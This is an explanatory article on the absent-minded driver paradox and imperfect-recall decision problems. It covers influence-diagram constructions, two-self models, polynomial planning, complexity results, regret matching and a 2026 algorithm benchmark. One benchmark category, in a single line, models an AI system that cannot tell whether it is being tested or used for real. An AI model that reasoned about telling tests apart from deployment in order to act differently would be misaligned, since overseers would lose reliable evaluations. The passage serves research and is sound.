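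Whether the graph definition counts an agent as absent-minded also depends on how the modeller draws the problem. In the construction with a policy variable, the driver has one decision D, whose rule node has one arrow, so the definition does not count him as absent-minded even though the problem is the same. A safer test is whether the agent can make the same kind of decision twice in one run, with the same observations and without knowing which occasion it is.

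### One random seed for both exits

The shared rule must randomize independently at each exit. Suppose instead that the driver draws a random number in the bar, writes it on his hand and continues at an exit only if the number is below some threshold. In the diagram, this adds a variable C for the number, with arrows to both D₁ and D₂. He reads the same number at both exits, so he takes the same action at both. This is a mixed strategy, and its expected payoff is at most 1.

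Fox and colleagues represent mixed policies in this way. The values of C are the complete deterministic plans, and C has its own rule node because the agent chooses how likely each plan is. They also consider behavioural mixtures, in which the first draw selects a probability p of continuing and the driver then makes a fresh draw with that probability at each exit. His expected payoff is an average of values of 4p − 3p², so it cannot exceed 4/3, which he reaches if the first draw always selects p = 2/3.

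A program makes the difference between the two kinds of randomness easy to see. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai writes the driver's problem as a few lines of code that call a function S once for each exit, first with a random input i and then with a random input j. The best S returns "exit" for one third of its possible inputs, which reproduces the behavioural strategy. Dai notes that removing the inputs leaves only deterministic strategies. If both calls received i, the program would describe the driver with a number on his hand.

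Real sources of randomness may lie between these cases. Suppose that with probability c the second draw merely repeats the first, and is otherwise independent. The driver then gets home with probability (1 − c)p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p(c + (1 − c)p). His expected payoff is

(4 − 3c)p − 3(1 − c)p².

This is the shared rule when c = 0 and the common seed when c = 1. At c = 1/3 the best p is 3/4, and the value drops to 9/8, from 4/3 at c = 0. Once c reaches 2/3, his best option is to continue every time, which gives him 1. A modeller who assumes independent draws should therefore have some reason to think they are independent.

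Something the driver observes can also replace the coin. Suppose each exit is foggy or clear with equal probability, independently of the other, and he continues in fog and exits in clear weather. His rule is deterministic, but the weather randomizes his actions independently at each exit, so his expected payoff is 5/4. If the whole road is instead either foggy or clear for the evening, the weather acts as a common seed, and the same rule, still shared by both exits, has an expected payoff of only 1/2.

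### Two selves in random order

Another way to unroll the problem leaves out shared rules and changes the story. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, treats the driver as two agents, and chance decides which of them acts first. Call the agents A and B, and let them continue with probabilities a and b. The diagram needs a chance variable F for who comes first, a decision for each agent, and no arrows into the decisions:

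```
F ----> U <---- A
        ^
        |
        B
```

If A comes first, the driver gets home when A continues and B exits, and reaches the motel when both continue. The expected payoff is 4a(1 − b) + ab = 4a − 3ab. If B comes first, it is 4b − 3ab. The two orders are equally likely, so the overall expected payoff is

½(4a − 3ab) + ½(4b − 3ab) = 2(a + b) − 3ab.

In the tree for this problem, agent A's information set contains one node where A acts first and one where A acts second. These nodes lie on different branches of the opening chance move, and the same is true for B. No path passes through an information set twice, so the problem no longer involves absentmindedness.

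Each agent takes the other's behaviour as given. For A, raising a changes the expected payoff at the rate 2 − 3b, so A wants to continue if b is below 2/3, wants to exit if b is above 2/3, and is indifferent at 2/3. So a = b = 2/3 is the only combination in which both agents do the same thing and neither would gain by changing. Its value is 2 × 4/3 − 3 × 4/9 = 4/3. Setting a = b = p turns the formula into 4p − 3p², so the reformulation gives the right payoff for every p the driver might use.

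The agents can do better if they behave differently from each other. With a = 1 and b = 0, the driver gets home whenever A comes first and lands in the disastrous area whenever B does, so his expected payoff is 2. Neither agent would want to change its choice. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the original driver cannot achieve this payoff.

The extra payoff from the asymmetric plan depends on each self knowing whether it is A or B. Suppose one exit has a red sign and the other a blue one, and a coin toss decided which the builders put first. A driver who knows this can continue at the red sign and leave at the blue one, for an expected payoff of 2. The absent-minded driver cannot tell the exits apart, so he has to follow the same rule at both. Gilboa's version removes the repeated information set that imposed this restriction in the tree, so a modeller who uses it has to add the restriction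 as a condition on the solution, a = b. In a mechanised graph, that means giving A and B a shared rule node, which makes the agent absent-minded again by the graph definition.

Looking for a symmetric equilibrium, as Gilboa does, is also weaker than maximising with a = b. If the payoffs are changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, the driver should always continue and get 2. But both selves always exiting is also a symmetric equilibrium, because it gives 1, and a self that switched to continuing would lower the expected payoff to 1/2.

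Gilboa argues that the driver should be modeled as two selves. He bases his rule that no path should pass through an information set twice on the classical principles of decision theory. In his view, the driver's apparent reason to change his plan on the road comes from a model that breaks those principles.

Piccione and Rubinstein reply that the paradox unsurprisingly disappears when the driver is treated as separate agents, because this rules out by definition that he controls what he will do at a later exit. They also object to the claim that the two-agent game is the correct description, because it does not fit the physical situation. They find it hard to believe that anyone would think about the drive as two selves who are equally likely to act first and who take each other's behaviour as given.

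Their second objection is strong against Gilboa's general claim, because nothing on the road corresponds to the chance move and the value of 4/3 depends on a symmetry condition that the tree does not contain. The objection is weaker against using the construction for calculation, since with a = b the construction gives the correct expected payoff for every rule. But the construction gets unwieldy with more exits. With three identical exits, chance has to choose among six orders.

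Unlike the original problem, the two-agent version can be played in a laboratory. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot make subjects absent-minded, but that two subjects can play Gilboa's agents. When they repeatedly re-paired subjects at random, they found strong support for the equilibrium that coincides with the driver's best plan. The formula above suggests why changing partners may matter. A fixed pair could settle into one continuing and the other exiting. In a large group with the driver's payoffs, continuing has the higher expected payoff when fewer than two thirds of the others continue, and exiting does when more than two thirds continue, so the share who continue should drift towards two thirds. The experiment supports the prediction for two separate people, but gives no evidence about how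 someone with a failing memory would drive.

### Shared rules in related models and in software

Variables in other graphical models routinely share a distribution. A dynamic Bayesian network describes a process over time with a copy of each variable for every time step, normally with the same conditional probabilities at each step. Fox and colleagues treat Markov games this way. In their graph, the state transitions and payoffs have shared distribution nodes, as do each agent's actions.

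There is an important difference between chance variables and decisions, however. If the weather tomorrow depends on the weather today with known probabilities, it makes no difference to any calculation whether the modeller writes those probabilities down once or copies them out for each day. The agent chooses the probabilities in a decision rule, so separate copies would allow it to choose differently each time. (For the same reason, sharing does matter in a dynamic Bayesian network when someone still has to estimate the probabilities from data.)

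Limited-memory influence diagrams drop the textbook convention that a decision maker remembers everything, but they still give each decision its own rule. Fox and colleagues cite Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson's 2001 paper on decisions with limited information among the earlier studies of imperfect recall with a single agent. In a limited-memory diagram, a decision depends only on the variables with arrows into it, so the lost key needs no special interpretation. Because the rules are separate, a limited-memory diagram of the drive with two decisions is the construction with free rules, and it gives 4.

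Similar care is necessary with software. Hammond and colleagues released PyCID, an open-source Python library for multi-agent influence diagrams, along with their 2021 paper. According to the paper, the library can plot diagrams and show which decisions depend on which others. It finds equilibria by working backwards through the parts of a game that one can solve separately, and where decisions depend on each other it converts that part into a tree and passes it to Gambit, an established program for solving games. The paper mentions no way to make two decisions share a rule. Since the conversion puts different decision variables into different information sets, someone who entered the driver's two exits as two decisions should expect the answer 4. (The description dates from 2021, so a user who needs shared rules should check the current code.)

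The policy variable avoids this in any program that handles ordinary influence diagrams. The user enters D with a grid of probabilities as its values and gives X₁ and X₂ the matching tables. The program then only has to pick the best value of a single decision, and with the four-point grid above it should return D = 2/3.

### Choosing a construction

| Construction | What the driver chooses | Best expected payoff |
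|---|---|---|
| Two decisions, free rules | a probability for each exit | 4 |
| Policy variable over probabilities, separate draws | one probability | 4/3 |
| Policy variable over actions, copied at both exits | one action for both exits | 1 |
| Two decisions, one shared rule node | one probability | 4/3 |
| One random seed, same deterministic response at both exits | the chance of each plan | 1 |
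| Two selves in random order, free rules | a probability for each self | 2 |
| Two selves in random order, a = b | one probability | 4/3 |

How to unroll a repeated decision depends first on whether the agent knows which occasion it is on. If it does, separate decisions with rules that are free to differ are correct, even if the agent has forgotten everything else. If it doesn't, the choice depends next on how the agent randomises. If it draws once and sticks to the result, the unrolled decisions need a common random seed, though it is simpler to use a single decision variable that is set once.

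For an agent that draws afresh each time, the policy variable is most convenient when the modeller only wants the best plan and has standard software to find it. The shared rule node is better when the analysis must also cover a change on a single occasion, or when the agent's observations would make the grid of policies too large. Gilboa's two selves are useful when a method does not accept trees with repeated information sets, as long as the modeller maximises subject to a = b.

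Two calculations will catch the mistakes in the table. The first is the driver's expected payoff at p = 1/2 on every occasion, which should be 5/4; a copied action or a common seed gives 1/2. The second is the value of the best policy that the construction permits, which should be 4/3; free rules give 4, and unconstrained selves give 2. For any other problem, one can work out the same two figures from a small version of its tree and check the diagram against them before using it on a large one.

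## How to find the best plan before the run begins

The driver's best plan came from writing his expected payoff as a formula in p and maximising it. The same method works for any decision tree, however many information sets it has and however often a path returns to them:

1. List the endpoints of the tree with their payoffs.
2. For each endpoint, multiply the probabilities along the path that leads to it. Chance nodes contribute fixed numbers, and the player's decisions contribute probabilities from the strategy.
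3. Multiply each product by the payoff at its endpoint, and add up the results.
4. Maximise this sum over the allowed strategies, in which the probabilities at each information set are non-negative and add up to 1.

If x stands for the whole strategy, z for an endpoint and u(z) for its payoff, the first three steps give

U(x) = Σ u(z) P(z | x), summed over all endpoints z.

Each P(z | x) is a product of fixed numbers and entries of x, so U is a polynomial. A path that visits an information set three times has three factors from the same rule. So the degree of U in one rule is at most the largest number of visits any path makes to that rule's information set, and it can be lower if terms cancel. Without absentmindedness, U has degree at most one in each rule.

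### Three visits, and several information sets

Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which the player can meet one information set three times, continuing with probability c each time. Exiting on the third occasion pays 10, continuing all three times pays 1, and exiting earlier pays 0. The expected payoff is

U(c) = c³ + 10c²(1 − c) = 10c² − 9c³.

Its derivative is 20c − 27c² = c(20 − 27c), which is zero at c = 0 and at c = 20/27, or about 0.74. A polynomial can also peak at the edge of the allowed range, so we compare U(0) = 0, U(1) = 1 and U(20/27) = 4000/2187, or about 1.83. The last is the largest, so the best plan is to continue with probability 20/27. This plan earns the payoff of 10 in about 14% of runs and the payoff of 1 in about 41%.

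With several information sets, the polynomial has several variables. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, use an example with three actions, L, C and R, at an information set that a path can meet twice, and two actions, X and Y, at another. The player earns 5 for L, R and X in that order, 1 for R followed directly by Y, and 0 otherwise. If l, r and x are the probabilities of L, R and X, the expected payoff is

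U = 5lrx + r(1 − x).

For fixed l and r, the payoff is linear in x, so only x = 0 and x = 1 need checking. With x = 0, the payoff is r, which is at most 1. With x = 1, it is 5lr, which reaches 5/4 at l = r = 1/2. The best plan therefore randomises at the first information set and always takes X at the second.

The agent never needs to randomise at an information set that no path passes through more than once, so we only need to consider probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 at the information sets where the agent is absent-minded.

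### Turning a polynomial into a decision tree

Every decision tree gives a polynomial, and Gimbert and colleagues prove the converse. For any polynomial in variables between 0 and 1, there is a one-player tree whose expected payoff equals that polynomial. The construction gives each variable its own information set and each term its own branch. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate it with 2x²y − 3xyz:

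```
chance --1/2--> [x] --yes--> [x] --yes--> [y] --yes-->  4
   |
   +-----1/2--> [x] --yes--> [y] --yes--> [z] --yes--> -6

("no" at any point ends the run with payoff 0)
```

Chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. The player then faces one decision for each factor in the term, and x, y and z are the probabilities of "yes" at the three information sets. The payoff at the end of a branch is the term's coefficient times the number of terms, which cancels the probability of ½. The expected payoff is ½ × 4x²y + ½ × (−6)xyz, as required. The player is absent-minded because the factor x² puts two decisions from the same information set on the upper branch. The best plan is x = y = 1 and z = 0, which gives an expected payoff of 2.

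A constant term needs no decisions, so its branch leads straight to an endpoint. If some variables are probabilities that must add up to 1, they become the actions of one information set. The tree stays small because it has one decision point for each factor of each term.

Different trees can have the same polynomial. Applied to the driver's formula 4p − 3p², the construction gives a chance move between a branch with one decision and a payoff of 8, and a branch with two decisions and a payoff of −6. This tree differs from the driver's, but its expected payoff is also 4p − 3p² for every p, so its best plan is also p = 2/3. Only the polynomial matters for planning. Any method for maximising polynomials can therefore find plans, and any proof that maximising polynomials is hard also shows that planning is hard.

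### How hard the general problem is

Tewolde and colleagues state a hardness result with a constant error margin, building on 1992 work by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo. For any fixed ε between 0 and 1/8, it is NP-complete to decide, given a decision tree and a target value v, whether some strategy earns at least v or every strategy earns at most v − ε. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even a rough estimate of the best value can therefore be infeasible to compute.

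A proof in the 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues helps explain why the best plan is hard to find. It starts from the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause contains three variables. In the corresponding tree, chance picks a clause, and the player assigns a value to each of its variables without knowing which clause it is. The payoff is 1 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 0 otherwise, so a strategy can earn 1 on average only if one assignment satisfies every clause. A player who tosses a coin for each variable earns 7/8 on average, since only one of the eight ways to assign three variables makes a clause false. The best average payoff for an unsatisfiable formula is therefore at most 1/8 below 1.

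This construction involves no absentmindedness, because the agent is asked about three different variables in each run. Forgetfulness alone can therefore make planning hard. With perfect recall, the best plan can be found in polynomial time.

Absentmindedness makes the exact problem harder still. Without it, one can write down an optimal deterministic plan and check its value, but an absentminded agent's best probabilities may be irrational. For example, p − p³ is largest at p = 1/√3. Gimbert and colleagues prove that deciding whether an absentminded player has a strategy that earns at least 0 is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The 2023 paper also shows that planning remains NP-hard for trees of depth three with a single information set, if the number of actions can grow.

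These results describe how the work grows in the worst case as trees get larger, so they don't show that a particular small problem is difficult. A problem with one information set and two actions gives a polynomial in one variable, which is easy to maximise numerically even if the agent can face the decision fifty times. With a few such information sets, one can try a grid of probabilities. A grid in steps of 0.01 has 101 strategies for one information set, about a million for three and about ten billion for five.

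Some methods for larger problems avoid the difficulty by assuming that the player is not absent-minded. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts a two-player game with imperfect recall into an equivalent game with perfect recall, which standard algorithms can solve, although the new game can be exponentially larger. The method assumes that players always know how many actions have been taken so far, so it does not apply to the driver.

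### What the fast methods look for

When finding the best plan takes too much computation, a common substitute is a first-order point, also called a KKT point after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. At such a point, no small change in the strategy raises the expected payoff in proportion to the size of the change. With a single probability p, the slope of U is zero if p lies strictly between 0 and 1, zero or negative at p = 0, and zero or positive at p = 1. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that these points are also equilibria of one theory of choice at the moment of acting.

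The driver's problem has only one first-order point, p = 2/3. The three-visit example has two: the best plan, at c = 20/27, and the plan of always exiting, at c = 0, which earns nothing. Raising c from 0 to 0.01 increases the payoff only to about 0.001, because the gain depends on c² and the slope at 0 is zero. The fast methods therefore guarantee only that no small change to the plan they find brings a first-order improvement, and a plan far from it may be much better.

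Projected gradient descent (ascent when maximising) repeatedly changes the probabilities in the direction that raises U fastest, and moves any disallowed result to the nearest allowed strategy. The user has to choose a step size. If the driver starts at p = 1/2 and adds the full slope, 4 − 6p, each time, he jumps to 1, then to 0, and keeps alternating between the two. If he adds a tenth of the slope instead, he moves to 0.6, 0.64 and 0.656, approaching 2/3. AMSGrad, a variant, adjusts its steps using running averages of past slopes, but the user still has to choose its settings.

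Regret matching needs no step size. It keeps a running total for each action at each information set, and repeats four steps:

1. Give each action a score. For every point in the information set, multiply the probability of reaching it by the expected payoff of taking the action there and following the current strategy everywhere else. The score is the sum of these products, which equals the slope of U in that action's probability.
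2. Average the scores, using the current probabilities as weights.
3. Add to each action's total the difference between its score and the average. This difference is the action's regret, the amount by which it did better than the current rule.
4. Set the new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. If no total is positive, keep the current rule.

The version called RM+ differs in one respect: it resets any negative total to zero after step 3. For the driver, continuing scores 4 − 2p and exiting scores 4p. Starting from p = 1/2 with both totals at zero, RM+ proceeds as follows:

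| Round | p | Score for continuing | Score for exiting | Average | New total for continuing | New total for exiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 1.36 | 2.74 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 2.69 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.76 | 1.40 |

The fifth value of p is 2.76/(2.76 + 1.40), or about 0.664. The expected payoff falls from 1.25 to 1 and then to 0.68 over the first two changes in p, before it rises close to 4/3. The early changes are large because the regret totals are still small, so one new regret can greatly alter their proportions.

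Such large moves can also be harmful. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent faces one decision four times and earns 16 only for continuing twice and then exiting twice, so its expected payoff is 16x²(1 − x)². The best plan is x = 1/2, with a payoff of 1. If regret matching starts at x = 0.4, it jumps to x = 1, where the payoff and the slope are both zero, and stays there. Gradient methods that start close enough to 1/2 find the best plan. Another of their examples has the opposite result.

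### The 2026 benchmark

Until recently, researchers had studied these problems mostly with pen and paper. Tewolde and colleagues built a set of 61 test problems, with trees ranging from 86 nodes to about 23 million, and used it to compare algorithms. The problems are of three kinds:

- **Simulation (20 problems).** An AI system cannot tell whether it is in a test or in real use.
- **Subgroup detection (23 problems).** An agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors. For privacy reasons, it forgets every unsuitable candidate it has checked, and so may check the same person again.
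- **Random trees (18 problems).** The layout, the information sets and the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, are all random.

An absent-minded agent in a detection problem should randomise. Suppose one of four candidates is suitable, each with equal probability, and the agent can make two checks. An agent that remembers its first check succeeds half the time. An absent-minded agent that follows a deterministic rule checks the same person twice and succeeds a quarter of the time. If it picks at random each time, its chance of success is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, almost as high as with memory.

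The study compared fast methods (gradient methods and regret matching) with Gurobi, a commercial solver that, if it finishes, guarantees a plan within a small tolerance of the global best. The fast methods stopped when they came within 10⁻⁶ of satisfying the first-order condition, after four hours (twelve for the three largest detection problems), or after 6,000 iterations. Each ran from 12 random starting strategies, and the study reports the median.

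| Method | Settings tried | Converged | Matched the best value found by any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | one | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 4 | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 27 | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | one | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | one | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi converged on 17 problems (27.9%), meaning it proved that its plan was the best, whereas the other methods counted as converged once they reached a first-order point. Gurobi did not finish on any simulation problem with more than 100,000 nodes, or on any other problem with more than about 20,000. On one simulation problem with 7,000 nodes, Gurobi took 96 seconds, while every fast method found the same value in 0.05 seconds.

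AMSGrad converged most often, but a method can converge quickly to a worse plan. On a detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, it converged after 23 minutes at a value of 15.87, while RM+ took more than three hours and reached 16.36. This comparison of values may be somewhat unfair to the gradient methods, because the study reports the setting of each that came closest to the first-order condition fastest, and a slower setting might have found a better plan.

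How much a planner loses by accepting a first-order point depends on the problem. The fast methods reached the best value on every simulation problem that Gurobi solved, but they did worse on random trees. On a tree with about 7,000 nodes, they stopped at about 0.5 within seconds, while Gurobi took 25 minutes to prove that the best value was 0.53. On another with 42,000 nodes, the best of the fast methods reached 0.65, while Gurobi found a plan worth 0.69 before running out of time.

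Restarting from several random strategies and keeping the best result reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In an appendix, Tewolde and colleagues describe a family of polynomials that includes 10(x¹⁰ − 0.1)², for a problem in which an agent can face the same decision up to 20 times. The best plan is x = 1, with a value of 8.1, but both kinds of fast method end at x = 0, with a value of 0.1, if they start below about 0.79. A single random start therefore fails 79% of the time, and twelve independent starts all fail about 6% of the time.

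### Why RM+ converges

The benchmark showed that regret matching often works on these problems, but did not prove that it must. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) proves that RM+ comes within ε of satisfying the first-order condition in a number of rounds that grows at most in proportion to 1/ε⁴. With several information sets, this bound requires the totals to start at suitable positive values. If they start at zero, as is usual, the proven bound grows as 1/ε⁸.

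The proof must account for the early jumps in the driver's table. Anagnostides and colleagues show that the combined totals keep growing as long as the strategy is not at a first-order point. Once the totals are large enough, each new regret changes the probabilities only slightly, and from then on every round raises the expected payoff.

Plain regret matching has no such guarantee. Anagnostides and colleagues construct games in which two players share a payoff and regret matching needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions. Each game is also a planning problem for one forgetful agent, which makes two choices and does not remember the first when it makes the second. Regret matching is slow in these games because an action's total regret can become negative. If a good action has a total of −1,000 and gains at most 1 per round, at least 1,000 rounds pass before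 the agent tries it. RM+ avoids this delay by resetting negative totals to zero.

These bounds do not explain the benchmark speeds. At the benchmark's tolerance of 10⁻⁶, 1/ε⁴ is 10²⁴, whereas RM+ met that tolerance within 6,000 iterations on 55 of the 61 problems. The proof also concerns only first-order points, so it does not explain why regret matching often found high values. Tewolde and colleagues leave that as an open question.

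## How to judge a choice at the moment of acting

A driver who chose p = 2/3 in the bar may ask, when he reaches an exit, whether that plan is still the best he can do. A rule is planning-optimal if it is best when judged before the run begins, for use on every occasion. It is action-optimal if it is best when judged at a decision point, given the agent's beliefs about which occasion this is. With perfect recall, a plan that is best at the outset remains best while the agent carries it out. Whether this holds for the absent-minded driver is disputed, and the answer depends on what we assume he controls when he chooses.

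### The driver's apparent reason to change his plan

Piccione and Rubinstein first pose the problem for a driver who cannot randomise. In the bar he decides always to continue, which has a payoff of 1. Under this plan he passes both exits on every drive, so when he comes to an exit he assigns probability 1/2 to being at each one. Exiting now has an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he would rather exit. But a driver who exits would have left the highway at the first opportunity, so this must be the first exit and he should continue, which returns him to his original plan.

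Randomising removes the circle, but he still wants to change his plan. Suppose he makes 900 drives with p = 2/3. He comes to the first exit 900 times and to the second 600 times, so 900 of his 1,500 arrivals are at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein call beliefs consistent with a plan when they match these long-run proportions. If α is the probability that this is the first exit, consistency requires

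α = 1/(1 + p),

which is 3/5 when p = 2/3.

Now let him choose a new probability r of continuing, for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, his expected payoff is 4r − 3r², as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, it is 4(1 − r) + r = 4 − 3r. Overall it is

H(r) = α(4r − 3r²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3r).

The slope of H is 7α − 3 − 6αr, which is zero at r = (7α − 3)/(6α). With α = 3/5, the best r is 1/3. By this calculation, keeping to 2/3 is worth 8/5 and switching to 1/3 is worth 9/5. But the expected payoff calculated at the bar is only 1 for a driver who always uses 1/3, compared with 4/3 for the original plan.

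The calculation holds α fixed at its value under the old plan. If the driver had been using 1/3, α would be 3/4, and by the same formula his best choice would be to switch to 1/2. Repeating the step gives 5/12, then 11/24, and the sequence converges to a value of p at which the best r equals p. Substituting α = 1/(1 + p) into the formula for the best r gives r = (4 − 3p)/6, which equals p only at p = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan time consistent if the agent, holding the beliefs that go with it, never sees a better plan for the remainder of the run. The driver's only time-consistent plan is therefore p = 4/9, which is worth 16/9 − 16/27 = 32/27 from the bar, or about 1.19.

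Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical because two reasonable principles conflict. The first is that an agent need not reconsider an optimal plan unless its information or preferences change. The driver's preferences have not changed, and he already knew in the bar that he would come to an exit. The second principle is that an agent should always maximise its expected payoff given its current beliefs.

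The conflict can also arise when the best plan is deterministic. In another of their examples, the agent can meet one information set twice and then reach another. It earns 1 for choosing L all three times, 3 for choosing L, R and R in that order, and 0 otherwise. If a and b are the probabilities of L at the two information sets, the expected payoff is a²b + 3a(1 − a)(1 − b), which is largest when the agent always chooses L. But at the repeated information set, an agent following this plan assigns probability 1/2 to being at each of the two points. Switching to R for all remaining choices therefore appears to be worth 3/2, more than the 1 from keeping to the plan.

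### Controlling only the present exit

Aumann and colleagues accept that the driver's considerations in the bar differ from those on the road, but deny that this leads to any inconsistency. Their reply, as Piccione and Rubinstein quote it, rests on two premises. First, when the driver is at one exit, he determines his action there and not at the other exit. Second, he knows that whatever reasoning holds at one exit also holds at the other. He should therefore take his behaviour at the other exit as given when he compares his options. A plan is action-optimal if he can do no better than follow it at the current exit, assuming that he follows it at the other.

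With p = 2/3, the driver's options compare as follows:

- Exiting gives 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so it is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing from the first exit brings him to the second, where he gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 2. Continuing from the second gives 1. Overall, continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Both actions are worth the same, so any random choice between them is worth that amount too, and the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. For a general p, exiting is worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). Continuing is better when p is below 2/3, and exiting is better when it is above. So p = 2/3 is the driver's only action-optimal plan, and it is also the planning-optimal one.

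Piccione and Rubinstein already included this approach in their original paper under the name "modified multiself", and they thank Aumann and the economist Roger Myerson for helping to shape it. They also proved that every planning-optimal behavioural strategy passes the test, but they dispute that this is the only correct test.

Given this result, the driver has no reason to abandon the plan, but no positive reason to follow it either. At p = 2/3, exiting with certainty on this one occasion would not lower his expected payoff, but doing so on every occasion would lower it from 4/3 to 0. He therefore needs something other than a comparison of actions at the exit to keep him randomising in the right proportion.

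The agreement also depends on randomisation. A driver who can only use deterministic plans has no action-optimal plan. If he always continues, exiting just this once seems to give an expected payoff of 2 instead of 1. If he always exits, he is certain to be at the first exit, and continuing just this once would take him home, for a payoff of 4 instead of 0. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox appears in full strength in this case, and they see no reason why a definition of rational choice should require a randomising device to be available.

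### Why the drive looks more valuable at an exit

The same plan is worth 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 at an exit. Of the 900 drives with p = 2/3, on average 300 end in the disastrous area, 200 at home and 400 at the motel. The payoffs total 200 × 4 + 400 × 1 = 1,200, an average of 4/3 per drive. The drives that end in the disastrous area reach one exit each, and the others reach two. If we instead list the eventual payoff at each of the 1,500 arrivals, we get 300 zeros, 400 fours and 800 ones, which total 2,400, an average of 8/5 per arrival. This average is higher because it counts each of the more successful drives twice, not because reaching an exit makes the driver better off.

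*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) isolates this effect by removing the driver's choice. A passenger sits in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits that look alike. At the start, his probability of reaching the end of the highway is 1/4. When he comes to an exit, he assigns probability 2/3 to it being the first, so his probability of reaching the end becomes 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. It rises even though he was certain from the start that he would come to an exit.

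Suppose someone offers him a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car reaches the end. At the start it has an expected loss of $5, but at an exit it has an expected gain of $3.33. A passenger who accepts at exits will buy a ticket at each one he passes. His expected gain over the whole trip is

½ × (−30) + ¼ × (−60) + ¼ × (200 − 60) = 5 dollars.

Tickets bought at the start or at the first exit lose $5 on average. Tickets bought at the second exit gain $20, and he reaches that exit half the time. He should therefore refuse at the start and accept at an exit, although he would refuse at the first exit if he could recognise it. Aumann and colleagues add that forgetfulness without absentmindedness can have the same effect. In their other example, the passenger's probability is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2.

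If the driver treats the time as unknown, he does learn something when he sees an exit. He could predict that he would come to an exit, but he could not have known in advance that he would be at one at the present moment. Piccione and Rubinstein show that their consistent beliefs then follow from ordinary conditional probability. The driver's evening has two periods, and he considers each equally likely to be the present one. In the first period he is at the first exit. In the second he is at the second exit with probability p, and has already left the highway with probability 1 − p. Seeing an exit rules out this last possibility, so the probability that he is at the first exit is ½ ÷ (½ + ½p) = 1/(1 + p), as before.

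### Piccione and Rubinstein's answer to their critics

In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein sort the responses by two questions: whether the driver makes a plan before he leaves, and whether at an exit he can control what he does later. Aumann and colleagues answer yes to the first and no to the second. Gilboa, who models the driver as two selves, answers no to both. Pierpaolo Battigalli's driver has a plan and can change his later behaviour only at information sets that the plan would never have reached. Joseph Halpern's driver controls what he does at later exits but reconsiders only at the first one. That makes α = 1, so H(r) equals the formula from the bar and has its maximum at 2/3.

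All four proposals therefore support p = 2/3, for different reasons. Piccione and Rubinstein find Halpern's assumption hard to make sense of. A driver might infer from his wish to change the plan that this is his first chance to do so, but it is unclear why a driver content with the plan should also rule out being at the second exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein call the premises of Aumann and colleagues possible and even plausible, but see nothing that makes them compulsory. Their critics had said that it would take wizardry for the driver to control his action at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a rational driver should treat a change of action as a single event from which he can infer nothing about his later behaviour, when he will later face identical circumstances. In their original paper, they saw some appeal both in assuming that a new choice applies only now and in assuming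 that it will apply again, but held neither assumption to be universally valid. They also called commitment to the best plan from the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They leave open how a driver who reasons at an exit should arrive at that plan.

The reply also contains a new version of the puzzle. A program draws the driver's action at each exit, continuing with probability 2/3. Before acting on its output, he can type Y to accept it, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some other probability p* here and at any later exit. Intuitively a rational driver should always type Y. But if he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, typing N is worth

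1.6 + 1.2p* − 1.8p*²,

which is more than 1.6 for every p* between 0 and 2/3. At p* = 1/3 it is 9/5.

This version makes it possible to check who controls what, because the replacement program physically continues to run. Take p* = 1/3, and suppose that the driver plans in the bar to type N with probability n whenever the program asks him. Replacing the program at the first exit is worth 1. Accepting there and replacing it at the second is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2, and accepting both times is worth 4/3. His expected payoff is

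n + (1 − n)[2n + (4/3)(1 − n)] = 4/3 + n/3 − 2n²/3,

which is highest at n = 1/4, where it is 11/8. So typing N occasionally is also better when judged from the bar. The new program carries an instruction forward to the second exit, which the driver's memory cannot do, and this makes it a different decision problem from the original one. His inclination to type N then no longer conflicts with good planning, although typing N every time would reduce his payoff to 1. The example therefore supports Aumann and colleagues to the extent that any control over later exits belongs in the tree. It does not settle whether a driver without such a device should expect to repeat his present choice.

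### What a choice settles, and how to weight the visits

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. On this theory, the driver's present choice determines only what he does now, because it has no effect on what he does at the other exit. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one should expect on learning that one takes it. If the driver exits here, he has strong evidence that he exits whenever he sees an exit, so the theory treats his choice as determining what he does on every occasion, including past ones. Tewolde and colleagues combine each theory with a rule for beliefs.

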